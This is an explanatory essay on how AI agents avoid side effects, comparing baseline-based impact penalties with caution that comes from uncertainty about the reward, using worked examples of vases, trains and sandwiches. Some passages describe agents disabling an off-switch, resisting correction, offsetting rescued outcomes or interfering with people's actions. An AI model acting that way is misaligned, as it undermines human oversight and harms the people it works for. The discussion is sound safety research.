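# Hidden reference points in agents that are cautious because they are unsure of the reward

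## How an agent infers a reward, and what a baseline does

A household robot has instructions to reach a door across a room, and a vase that the instructions don't mention stands on the shortest path. If the robot earns reward only for reaching the door quickly, it will go through the vase, because nothing in its objective makes a broken vase worse than a whole one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used nearly the same example, with a robot moving a box, to introduce the side effects problem. An objective that covers one task gives no weight to the rest of the world, so an agent that optimizes it may do a lot of damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list in advance everything a robot might damage, so researchers have looked for general ways to make agents careful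 with things their instructions leave out.

One approach penalizes change itself. The designer picks a baseline, which is a state or policy to compare with (for example, the room as the robot found it), and the agent loses reward as the world departs from it. Another approach makes the agent unsure of its own objective. The agent treats instructions and human behaviour as evidence about what people want, works out how probable each possible objective is, and avoids plans that would be terrible under one it cannot rule out. The basic equations for this approach contain no baseline. Whether such an agent really does without one depends on what a baseline does and on details of how agents infer and plan.

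### States, features and weights

Both approaches usually describe the world as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states (where the robot is, whether the vase is whole), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states that results. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted a little.

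Much of the work on inferring rewards also assumes that reward is linear in features, which are measured properties of a state. If φ is the vector of features and w is the vector of their weights, the reward is r = w·φ. A trajectory's feature counts are the totals of each feature along it, and its total reward is the dot product of w and those counts.

Suppose the room has three features: reaching the door, steps taken and vases broken. The direct path takes six steps and breaks the vase, so its feature counts are (1, 6, 1). A detour takes eight steps and breaks nothing, so its counts are (1, 8, 0). If the designer sets the weights to (10, −1, 0), the direct path earns 10 − 6 = 4 and the detour earns 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot breaks the vase to save two steps. This happens because the weight on broken vases is zero, which the designer probably never chose on purpose.

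### The reward posterior, and two ways to plan with it

An agent that infers its reward treats the weights as unknown. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard Bayesian version of this inference, which starts with a prior p(r), a probability distribution over reward functions before the agent sees any evidence. The agent's hypothesis space is the set of reward functions to which it gives some probability, and no evidence can add one that the prior excluded.

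Next comes a likelihood, p(D | r), which is the probability of the observed behaviour D if r were the person's true reward. The usual choice gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β Q\*(s, a)). Here Q\*(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, who use a close relative of this model, describe its intuition: people act almost at random when little depends on the choice and nearly always choose well when a lot does. Bayes' theorem then yields the reward posterior:

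p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D)

Suppose the robot's prior gives probability 0.9 to a vase weight of 0 and 0.1 to a vase weight of −10. The robot watches its owner, Alice, cross the room, and each crossing is a single choice between the two paths, with β = 1. Alice would take the detour about 12% of the time if she did not care about vases, and almost always if she did. One detour raises the probability that she cares from 0.10 to about 0.48, and a second raises it to about 0.89. But if the robot has only seen her cross the room when there was no vase in it, both hypotheses predict the same behaviour and the probability stays at 0.10. Bajgar and colleagues stress the related point that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations.

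Given a posterior, a risk-neutral agent chooses the plan with the highest average reward over it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that this is equivalent to planning with the posterior's mean, so the spread of the posterior makes no difference to an agent that expects no further evidence. If Alice never met a vase, the mean vase weight is −1. The direct path then has an average reward of 3 and the detour has 2, so the robot breaks the vase. After one observed detour, the mean weight is about −4.8, and even a risk-neutral robot takes the detour.

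Risk-averse planning chooses a plan that does well under the worst reward hypotheses. The strictest form considers only the single worst one. Without any evidence from Alice, the direct path could be worth −6, while the detour is worth 2 whatever she thinks of vases, so the robot takes the detour. A milder form, conditional value at risk, averages over a fixed share of the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. The robot can therefore become careful because it has learned something about vases or because its planning rule gives extra weight to bad possibilities it has not ruled out, and only in the second case does the caution come from uncertainty.

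Bajgar and colleagues compared risk-neutral and risk-averse planning on 100 random eight-by-eight grids, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100. With a slow but accurate method of sampling the posterior, the risk-neutral policy averaged 112.1 over the posterior and 59.9 in the worst tenth of cases. (Averages over the posterior can exceed 100 because the true reward sets the scale.) The risk-averse policy averaged 107.7 and scored 62.1 in the worst tenth. With their own faster approximation, risk aversion lowered the average much more, from 106.4 to 89.6, and raised the worst-tenth score only from 49.0 to 49.7. Both worst-tenth gains are smaller than the standard errors, so the experiment is weak evidence that risk aversion helps much in such grids.

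It is better evidence of what risk aversion avoids. The policy that was best under the true reward scored −4.1 in the worst tenth of cases under the accurate posterior. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the best policy did not avoid the others, where the posterior still allowed for negative rewards, so an agent that plans for the bad cases has a reason to stay where the demonstrator went.

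### The explicit penalty

The approach with a stated baseline needs none of this machinery. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals:

R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b_t)

R_spec is the reward the designer wrote, s_t is the state at time t, b_t is the baseline state at that time, d measures the distance between s_t and b_t, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. In the room, if d counts broken vases that are not broken in the baseline state, the direct path scores 4 − λ, so the robot goes around whenever λ is above 2.

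Penalizing irreversible changes has an advantage over forbidding them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. A rule against irreversible changes would forbid both. With a well-chosen penalty weight λ, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large gain from cooking the omelette. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) suggests that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer believes the written reward might be, so λ also represents a belief about the reward, as a single number.

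The choice of distance d matters as much as the weight on it. Amodei and colleagues observed that a spinning fan could count as unchanging or constantly changing, depending on how the designer represents the state. Later measures try to avoid lists of objects altogether. Krakovna and colleagues count the states that the agent can no longer reach as easily as it could from the baseline, and Turner and colleagues measure how far an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Both still need a baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, trace this need to the idea of low impact itself, since saying that an action made little difference means comparing the world with a default world in which the action did not happen.

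### Three baselines and their failures

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It works well as long as nothing but the agent changes the world. Shah and colleagues put a toy train in the room and penalized an agent for any departure from the features of the starting state. The agent immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. An agent has an interference incentive when it has a reason to stop events that it did not cause and that its task does not require it to stop. The starting-state baseline creates this incentive wherever the world changes by itself, as with the moving hands of a clock, an example from Turner and colleagues.

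The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The agent finds this state by simulating an inaction policy, which always does nothing. The train also moves in the simulation, so the agent isn't penalized for the train's movement. This baseline can fail when the task is to prevent something. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so keeping it whole counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting, and several versions of the penalty produced it in the experiments.

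Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. This baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, so it branches off from the previous state. The agent is penalized for each effect only once, and a rescued vase is already part of the next comparison. But doing nothing, even for a moment, can be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would lead to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

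The stepwise baseline also misses delayed effects of the agent's earlier actions. A partial remedy is to simulate inaction further into the future, both with and without the latest action, and compare the results. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where this remedy fails. A robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the robot closes the door. The robot receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. One step later, the baseline future already includes the vase breaking, so the robot has no reason to go back and close the door.

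Researchers have not agreed on the best baseline. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues favoured stepwise inaction, but the 2020 paper recommended running the inaction policy from the start. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) returns to the stepwise version because it penalizes each effect only once and never penalizes inaction. Lindner and colleagues argue that the field needs a new baseline, since the existing ones either permit all offsetting or rule out all of it, and people want some kinds, such as closing the door.

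### Three jobs in one

Part of the difficulty is that a baseline serves three purposes, and a state or policy that suits one may be bad for another.

A baseline gives the agent a zero point from which to count its losses, because the baseline state is at distance zero from itself. Rewards alone don't provide a zero point, since, as Turner and colleagues note, adding a constant to the whole reward function leaves the best policy unchanged. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds a similar gap when rewards are inferred from a change in an agent's behaviour. In the special case where that change is exactly a Bayesian update, it determines the relative incentives, but it determines the absolute rewards only up to a baseline that can differ between contexts. For an agent with many reward hypotheses, the zero point is the outcome that has value zero under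 every hypothesis. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, choose the course of events in which nobody deploys the agent. They call its expected total reward the baseline value and treat anything below it as detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline value, so the result is detrimental but not catastrophic.

A baseline also filters out events the agent did not cause. If someone eats a meal while the agent works, the meal is gone, and an agent penalized for any lost possibility would have a reason to take the food away. Comparing the outcome with a default in which the person eats anyway removes that reason. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) regard this as the whole purpose of a baseline policy. They write that if the default turns out badly, the agent has not caused the bad outcome, so it is not a side effect of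 the agent's actions.

Finally, a baseline stands in for human preferences. A penalty on change makes sense as a safety measure only if the default is acceptable, and there are reasons to expect that it often is. Shah and colleagues argue that the inaction baseline appeals to people because they have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an action is more likely than inaction to spoil things. Marklund and colleagues add that people go on improving the world after the agent arrives, and that human tastes evolved to fit the Earth. For example, people want oxygen, and the air contains it, though nobody chose the level. Turner and colleagues observe that each of the usual baselines depends on a different version of the assumption that the default is acceptable. Using the starting state assumes that the world already suits the right objective. Using inaction assumes that processes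 under way will make the world suit it, and using stepwise inaction assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

The failures above look less alike once we separate the baseline's job of filtering out what would happen anyway from its job of standing in for people's preferences. The toy train breaks because the starting state doesn't filter out changes that would happen anyway. The stepwise baseline filters badly in the case of the open door, since it treats effects of the agent's own actions as things that would happen anyway. The vase goes back on the belt because the inaction baseline stands in for preferences that nobody has; the task was meant to prevent the default outcome. On the winding road, too, nobody wants the default. The distinction also explains a disagreement in the literature between researchers who have different jobs in mind. Lindner and colleagues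 write that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and count the crash as a fundamental objection to inaction baselines. Krakovna and colleagues, in 2020, say that the baseline policy need be neither safe nor effective.

### A reward function as evidence

In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed, the agent infers the reward function the designer intended. Its evidence is the one the designer wrote, called the proxy reward, and the environment for which it was written. Their example is a robot that must drive to a target across a map. The designer expects grass and dirt, prefers dirt, and tests the reward on maps that contain only those, but the robot later encounters lava. A robot that takes the proxy reward literally may drive straight in, because the weight the proxy gives lava is accidental. A robot that knows about the test maps can reason that any weight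 on lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so the written weight carries no information about what the designer wants. Its posterior over that weight stays wide, and risk-averse planning takes it around the lava.

That reasoning uses no starting state or "do nothing" action, which makes the approach attractive to people dissatisfied with the three flawed baselines. In 2016, before the method existed, Amodei and colleagues suggested giving an agent a prior over rewards under which random changes are more likely to be bad than good, but they noted that someone would have to define the baseline from which to count the changes. A reference point is anything in an agent's design, stated or not, that fixes what counts as a change, a loss or an unknown, and a baseline is one kind. The question is whether an agent whose caution comes from a reward posterior can do without reference points,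 or whether it still has some that nobody wrote down.

One view is that an agent that is cautious because it is unsure of the reward needs no baseline, because it can learn which changes matter from evidence about what people want. Another is that the designer should openly state a default course of action, because an agent without one has reasons to interfere in events it did not cause. A third view, inspired by an appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*, is that the agent still has a reference point, but it is in the planning rule, the prior, the features or the training environment instead of the penalty.

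## The case that an agent unsure of the reward needs no baseline

A side-effect penalty measures change, so it needs a baseline to measure from. An agent with a reward posterior only has to compare the outcomes it could bring about with one another. On this view, the agent doesn't need a baseline for any of the three purposes a baseline serves. It learns from evidence what people prefer, so it doesn't have to take the default as a guide. It has no general objection to change, so the movement of a toy train needs no exemption. And if it is risk-neutral, its choices don't depend on where the zero point lies.

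### Constants cancel in an average

Suppose the agent gives probability p_i to reward hypothesis i, and V_i(π) is the total reward of plan π under that hypothesis. Risk-neutral planning picks the plan with the highest average, Σ p_i V_i(π). Now add a constant c_i to the total under each hypothesis, with a different constant for each if you like. The average becomes

Σ p_i (V_i(π) + c_i) = Σ p_i V_i(π) + Σ p_i c_i

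The last sum is the same for every plan, so the ranking of plans stays as it was.

In the room with the vase, the direct path averaged 3 and the detour 2. If we add 100 to the value of every path under the hypothesis that Alice cares about vases, which has probability 0.1, both averages rise by 10 and the direct path's is still 1 higher. The designer could set zero at the room as the robot found it or at an ideal room, and could even use a different zero for each hypothesis, without changing what the robot does.

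In *Intertheoretic Utility Comparison: Simple Theory*, Stuart Armstrong makes the same point about an agent unsure of its own utility function. If utility function u has probability p, adding a constant c to u adds pc to the weighted average for every option, so their ranking stays the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that shifting the features of all trajectories by the same vector does not change which trajectory has the highest expected reward, but it can change which one a risk-averse planner chooses.

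They also prove that the posterior an agent derives from a proxy reward stays the same if the features in the training environment shift by a constant vector, because the shift multiplies the likelihood and its normalizing constant by the same factor. Similarly, when the agent learns from Alice's choices, adding a constant to the value of every action in a state leaves the probability of each action unchanged. The agent therefore can't learn these constants from its evidence, but a risk-neutral planner doesn't need them. This strongly supports the view, since an unknowable zero point would be a serious problem if plans depended on it.

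### When the agent can end the episode

The cancellation requires every plan to receive the same constant. Rewards usually arrive step by step, and a constant c per step adds cT to a plan that lasts T steps. If every episode has the same length, cT is the same for every plan and still cancels. The constant also cancels if episodes run forever and rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, since every plan then gains c/(1 − γ).

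But suppose the robot's episode ends when it reaches the door. The robot then collects the constant six times on the direct path and eight times on the detour. Adding 1 per step under both hypotheses raises the averages from 3 and 2 to 9 and 10, so the robot takes the detour. It does so without having learned anything about vases, because the extra 1 cancels the penalty for each step and a longer path no longer lowers the total reward.

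*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate people, isolates this effect in an environment with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or it can enter the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. The two versions differ by a constant of 2 per step, but the agent should stay as long as possible in the first and leave at once in the second.

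The effect also spoils training in practice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested agents whose reward depends on how closely their behaviour resembles demonstrations. Agents whose rewards were always positive kept going until the time limit and failed the task in every environment. Agents whose rewards were always negative ended episodes early, which helped where completing the task was the only way to end an episode but lowered the success rate where there were other ways to end it.

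An agent that infers its reward is especially prone to this problem because its evidence may not determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that adding a constant to a function learned from people's preferences doesn't change how well it fits the preference data, so the function's level is arbitrary. If a designer uses the function as a reward in tasks of varying length, that level can determine whether the agent has an incentive to end the task.

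One remedy in that paper is to treat the end of an episode as a state in which the agent remains forever with a reward of 0, so that all episodes have the same infinite length. But this 0 is still a zero point, because it sets the value of being finished, with which the agent will compare every further step. The cancellation argument therefore holds when the agent can't change how long it collects reward, but when it can, somebody has to decide what an ended episode is worth.

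### An agent that expects to learn the reward later

Cancellation alone doesn't make an agent careful, since the risk-neutral robot broke the vase. A defender of the view has to explain where caution could come from without a baseline or risk aversion. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) offers an explanation.

They use an assistance game, a model in which a human and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the human knows. In their version, the delayed specification game, the human says nothing until a random time t and then reveals the whole reward function. The agent starts with a probability distribution D over reward functions, has no other way to learn about the reward, and can't affect when the human speaks. Once it knows the reward, it follows the best policy for it, so the remaining question is how it should act before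 then. One of their examples is an empty restaurant that expects customers. Until the first order determines what the kitchen should cook, the staff should prepare for a range of orders.

Their Theorem 2.7 splits the value of the agent's earlier behaviour into two parts. Apart from a constant factor, it amounts to

E[ Σ_{i<t} γ^i R̄(s_i) + γ^t V_D(s_t) ]

Here R̄ is the average of the reward functions in D, and V_D(s) is the average, over D, of the most reward the agent could collect from state s if it knew which function was correct. The first part is the reward the agent can expect while it is still guessing. The second is its ability to pursue whatever goal the human then reveals. Neither part contains an inaction policy or a starting state to preserve.

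The second part can make the agent careful because the agent can choose a different plan for each possible goal once it knows which goal it has. Suppose that after the robot has crossed the room, Alice will ask it either to put flowers in the vase or to throw the vase away. The two requests are equally likely, and carrying out the right one is worth 6. The direct path still earns 4 and the detour earns 2. If the vase is whole, the robot can carry out either request, so it will earn 6 later. If the vase is broken, the robot can only throw away the pieces, so it expects to earn 3. Ignoring discounting, the direct path totals 7 and the detour totals 8, so the robot goes around the vase.

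If Alice were never going to speak, the robot would have to guess. It would then expect only 3 later even with the vase intact, so the direct path would be better, 7 to 5. The robot protects the vase only because it expects to learn more. More generally, the theorem implies that as the expected time of the announcement goes to infinity, the agent can't do better than maximize the average reward R̄.

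If the human has a fixed probability p of speaking at each step, the agent can treat its situation as an ordinary Markov decision process with reward (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV_D(s) and discount factor (1 − p)γ. Ordinary decision processes are generally far easier to solve than problems with hidden information. The future-tasks method that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 is approximately a special case in which each hypothesis rewards a single state and all the hypotheses are equally likely.

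*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves a related result for agents that help a person by maximizing the person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions influence the future. Over a long enough horizon, maximizing empowerment guarantees a lower bound on the average reward the person obtains across many possible goals. The proof assumes that the possible rewards are uniformly distributed over a simplex, so they are never negative and always add up to the same total. The proof therefore needs no baseline, but this assumption fixes the zero and the scale of every hypothesis in advance.

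*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games in which the human and the assistant interact repeatedly. It measures performance by the gap between the reward the two earn and the reward the best pair of policies in hindsight would have earned. Adding a constant to the reward of every round does not change that gap either.

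### A baseline that makes no difference

Proposition 3.3 of the 2022 paper rewrites the solution of the game so that it looks like a side-effect penalty:

R(s_i) = R̄(s_i) − p/(1 − p) · ( E[V_D(s_i^∅)] − V_D(s_i) )

The state s_i^∅ is where the world would be at step i if the agent had followed some other policy, π^∅, from the start. If π^∅ always does nothing, s_i^∅ is the inaction baseline. The average reward R̄ replaces the reward the designer wrote, and p/(1 − p) replaces the penalty weight λ. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner therefore interprets λ as the odds that the agent learns the true reward at any given step. With p = 0.1 the weight is 1/9, and with p = 0.5 it is 1.

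However, the proposition lets π^∅ be any policy, including one that stands still or one that smashes every vase in the house. The state π^∅ would have reached by step i depends only on π^∅ and the starting state, not on what the agent does. The term E[V_D(s_i^∅)] is therefore the same for every policy the agent considers, so it can't change how the agent ranks them. The proof introduces the term by subtracting a constant from the quantity the agent maximizes.

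Proposition 3.3 solves the offsetting problem, in which an agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back, because the difference from the default can be positive or negative. If an intact vase leaves the agent better able to pursue later goals, rescuing it counts as a gain over the default, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. The result doesn't automatically extend to the stepwise baseline, which branches off from a state that the agent's earlier actions helped to produce.

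Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency*, does depend on its baseline. The agent has a set of auxiliary reward functions and pays a penalty based on |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| for each, where ∅ is the "do nothing" action. A constant added to an auxiliary reward normally cancels in this difference. The comparison with doing nothing, however, can change the ranking of actions, and one reason is the absolute value. Consider two plans that leave the agent's ability to pursue later goals at 8 and at 6:

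| What the agent counts | Baseline of 7 | Baseline of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed difference | +1 and −1: the plan worth 8 wins | +2 and 0: the plan worth 8 wins |
| Penalty on the absolute difference | 1 and 1: the plans tie | 2 and 0: the plan worth 6 wins |
| Penalty on decreases only | 0 and 1: the plan worth 8 wins | 0 and 0: the plans tie |

Moving the baseline has no effect on the first row but makes the worse plan win in the second. A penalty on decreases alone, like the one in relative reachability, avoids that result but still makes the agent indifferent between the plans when the baseline is low enough.

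Turner and colleagues used the absolute value, which penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. People wouldn't otherwise mind if the agent became better able to do what they want. But if they are about to switch it off, doing nothing leads to a state in which it can't pursue any goal. Hiding from them would raise its abilities compared with that default, so a penalty on decreases alone wouldn't apply. In their Correction environment, an agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. The full method left the switch alone, while the variant that penalized only decreases disabled it. The baseline therefore helped protect the off-switch, and an agent that solves the delayed specification game has no equivalent baseline. The 2022 paper acknowledges that such an agent may prevent people from correcting it.

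These experiments also illustrate the condition on episode length. The auxiliary rewards lay between 0 and 1, and ending the episode reduced the value of all of them to zero. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so it counted as losing every auxiliary goal at once, and agents with λ above 1 never reached it.

### The gridworld test

In a 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues tested the delayed specification criterion in two small grids. In Options, the agent can reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. In Damage, a person paces back and forth in the agent's way. Every episode lasted 20 steps even if the agent reached the goal, so the agent couldn't gain by ending it early. Turner and colleagues compared an agent that used attainable utility preservation with one that only maximized the written reward, and scored each as if it learned the true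 reward at step 10, adding the reward from its first ten steps to the most it could obtain afterwards.

Over 1,000 random reward functions, the penalized agent did better than the unpenalized one on 78% of them in Options, by an average of 15.59 points. In Damage it did better on only 49%, with an average advantage of 1.22 points and a median of −0.03. The authors don't know why Damage differs. With a reward that favoured reaching the goal and punished the side effect, the penalized agent won by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. The authors call this unsurprising because they had designed the method to pass such cases. When they reversed the sign of that reward, the penalized agent lost by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage.

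These figures support the no-baseline view less than they may seem to. The agent that did well had a built-in "do nothing" comparison, and nobody tested an agent that solved the game directly. The experiment shows that a method with a baseline can score well on a criterion without one. The penalized agent's auxiliary rewards also came from the same uniform distribution as the 1,000 test rewards, which should have favoured it. In an extra experiment, removing the absolute value produced the same behaviour. But the formula given for that variant penalizes gains in ability and rewards losses, the reverse of Proposition 3.3, so the experiment doesn't test the signed form that makes the baseline irrelevant.

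The authors also acknowledge that the distribution D "is also hard to specify". V_D is an average over D, so a designer who no longer has to choose a baseline still has to choose which goals the agent should remain able to pursue. The authors hope that methods such as attainable utility preservation produce behaviour that is reasonably insensitive to D. If breaking things makes most goals harder to achieve, the agent would take the same care under many distributions.

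Turner's thesis has some evidence on this from SafeLife, a set of larger grid environments in which agents should avoid disturbing green patterns. The penalized agent had a single auxiliary reward, based on a one-dimensional summary of what it had seen while exploring at random. Its side effects were 28% of an ordinary agent's in one task, 39% in a second, 63% in a third and about three quarters in the fourth. With an auxiliary reward based on a random projection of the observations, side effects fell to 52% of the ordinary agent's in the second task but fell little in the others. An uninformative reward can therefore prevent surprisingly many side effects, but the choice of reward still made a large difference.

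### The units of the hypotheses do not cancel

A reward function has a unit as well as a zero. For an agent with only one hypothesis, the unit doesn't matter either, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best plan unchanged. With two hypotheses it does matter. If one favours plan a by 1 and an equally likely one favours plan b by 2, then b is better by 0.5 on average, and the agent picks b. Multiplying the first hypothesis's rewards by ten makes a better by 4 on average, so the agent picks a, even though that hypothesis still ranks the plans the same way. Armstrong writes that scaling a utility function is a problem but translating it is not.

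The robot's two hypotheses about Alice didn't raise this difficulty because in both, reaching the door had a weight of 10 and each step a weight of −1, so a step could serve as a common unit. Without a common unit, the robot's decision can depend on which unit it uses. Suppose two robots both believe that Alice values a vase at either 1 minute or 100 minutes of delay, with equal probability. The robot that counts in minutes gives the vase an average value of 50.5 minutes and will make a long detour to save it. The robot that counts in vases gives a minute an average value of 0.505 vases, so it will break the vase to save anything more than about two minutes.

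Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, ran into this problem when training agents to act on several ethical theories at once. If one theory counts in utils and another in micro-utils, the second will have undue influence on a weighted sum. One of their solutions is a voting method that subtracts each theory's average from its values and divides the result by the values' typical spread. Subtracting the average doesn't affect the choice, as the argument about constants implies, but dividing by the spread does, and the spread depends on which states the agent encounters.

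In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong reports on work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill that compared five ways to put utility functions on a common scale. They found none clearly superior to the others in every way. The simplest rescales each hypothesis so that its best and worst available plans are the same distance apart. Suppose the first hypothesis has a probability of 0.6 and favours a by 1, and the second has a probability of 0.4 and favours b by 2. If a and b are the only plans, this rule makes both distances equal to 1, and a wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add a plan c that is worth 9 less than b under the first hypothesis and the same as a under the second. Although c is not the best plan under either hypothesis, it widens the first hypothesis's range from 1 to 10. The preference for a therefore shrinks to a tenth of its former size, and b wins by 0.4 to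 0.06.

A defender of the view can answer that Alice's occasional mistakes are evidence of the reward's scale, because in the usual model of her choices, multiplying the reward by ten makes her choose the better action much more reliably. But her choices depend only on the reward multiplied by β, the number that measures her reliability. The agent can separate the two only if it has some other source of knowledge about β, such as an assumption that β is the same under every hypothesis.

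A unit is not a baseline, since it doesn't mark any state as neutral, but some ways of choosing a unit reintroduce a default policy. Another of the five methods uses as each hypothesis's unit the difference between the average result of a random policy and the result of the best policy. Turner and colleagues divide their penalty by the total value of the auxiliary goals when the agent does nothing, so the "do nothing" action sets both the unit and the baseline.

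## The case for stating a default course of action openly

An agent that avoids breaking a vase in case someone later wants to put flowers in it may also stop a person from eating a sandwich, because nobody could have the sandwich later. Krakovna and colleagues conclude in their 2020 paper on future tasks that such an agent needs a stated default course of action, so that it can ignore losses that would have happened anyway.

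### Rewarding an agent for what it could still do

Their starting point is that side effects matter because people will want other things done in the same place afterwards. As Krakovna explained on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, a broken vase wouldn't matter in a throwaway room that nobody would use again. The method therefore adds an auxiliary reward for the agent's ability to complete an unknown second task:

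r_aux(s) = κ · D(s) · Σ F(i) V_i(s)

In each future task i, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching one particular goal state and 0 for anything else. F(i) is the probability of task i. V_i(s) is γ^N, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal from s. With γ = 0.99, a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.90, and an unreachable goal is worth 0. κ is the weight given to future tasks relative to the current one. In this method, 1 − γ is the chance at each step that the current task ends and a new one begins, so D(s) is 1 − γ until the current task ends and 1 after that.

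The prior F is uniform, so every possible state of the world is equally likely to be the next goal. Krakovna and colleagues expect these simple tasks to cover more complicated ones, since an agent that breaks neither of two vases can also do a task that needs both. The setup closely resembles the delayed specification game, with future tasks as the reward hypotheses. So far it contains no default policy.

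An older method rewards the agent only for being able to return to the starting state, which is equivalent to having a single future task. This fails when the current task makes returning impossible. For example, an agent that has to break eggs for an omelette loses the whole reward with the first egg, and then has no reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire. If the reward covers many future tasks, the fire still greatly reduces the agent's reward.

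### A reason to take the sandwich

To define interference, Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent with no current task, which earns only the auxiliary reward. Let π′ be the baseline policy, such as standing still, and let W_π(s₀) be the total discounted auxiliary reward that policy π earns from the starting state. The agent has an interference incentive if some policy π satisfies

W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

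In other words, an agent that nobody has asked to do anything should have no reason to depart from the default.

Their smallest example has two abstract states. In the sandwich case, x₀ is the state where the sandwich is on the plate, and x₁ is the state where someone has eaten it. The world stays in x₀ while the agent holds the sandwich back. Otherwise it moves to x₁ and stays there. Task 0 needs the sandwich whole and task 1 needs it gone. From x₀, the agent can do task 0 at once, or do task 1 a step later by letting someone eat the sandwich, so task 0 is worth 1 and task 1 is worth γ. From x₁, task 0 is worth 0 and task 1 is worth 1.

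Both policies earn the same reward in the first state. After that, leaving out a common factor of γκ, standing by earns F(1) and holding the sandwich back earns F(0) + γF(1). The agent therefore has an interference incentive whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

With a uniform prior and γ = 0.99, standing by earns 0.5 and holding back earns 0.995. The incentive to hold back disappears only if the prior odds on the eaten sandwich are at least 100 to 1. The odds must be this high because holding the sandwich back only delays task 1 by a step, while letting the person eat it makes task 0 impossible. If handing the sandwich back took ten steps, odds of about 10 to 1 would be enough. A more patient agent with γ = 0.999 would need odds of 1,000 to 1 in the original example.

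In all but the smallest rooms, a uniform prior over states favors the wrong outcome. If the sandwich could lie on any of twenty squares, twenty goal states include it for each one in which it is gone. A designer could correct this only by working out how each event will turn out by default and giving that outcome a hundred times the weight of the alternatives, which would put a baseline into the prior.

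### Filtering out what would have happened anyway

The fix keeps the uniform prior and adds an imaginary second agent, the reference agent. The reference agent starts from the state the world would be in now if the default policy had run from the beginning. For each future task, both agents head for the goal, the first to arrive waits for the other, and the real agent gets the reward only when both are there. If the reference agent can't reach the goal, the real agent gets no reward for that task, whatever it does.

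In a deterministic environment, this changes the value of a task from V_i(s) to the smaller of V_i(s) and V_i(s′), where s′ is the reference agent's starting point. In the two-state example, the reference agent is in x₁ after one step, with no sandwich. Task 0 is now worth nothing, and task 1 is worth 1 if the agent stood by and γ if it held the sandwich back. Standing by therefore has value F(1) and holding back only γF(1), so standing by is better under any prior that gives task 1 some probability.

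The general proof uses the same reasoning. Suppose the real agent needs N steps to reach a goal and the reference agent needs N′. The reward arrives after the larger of the two, so it is worth at most γ^N′. An agent that follows the default policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns exactly γ^N′ on every task. No other policy can earn more when the rewards are added up over tasks and time steps.

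The baseline matters here because the minimum caps the agent's gains. If the agent only subtracted the reference agent's value from its own, it would subtract the same amount from every plan and would still take the sandwich. This is why the baseline could be left out of the delayed specification game, and why an agent that solves that game may interfere if enough of its possible goals require the sandwich.

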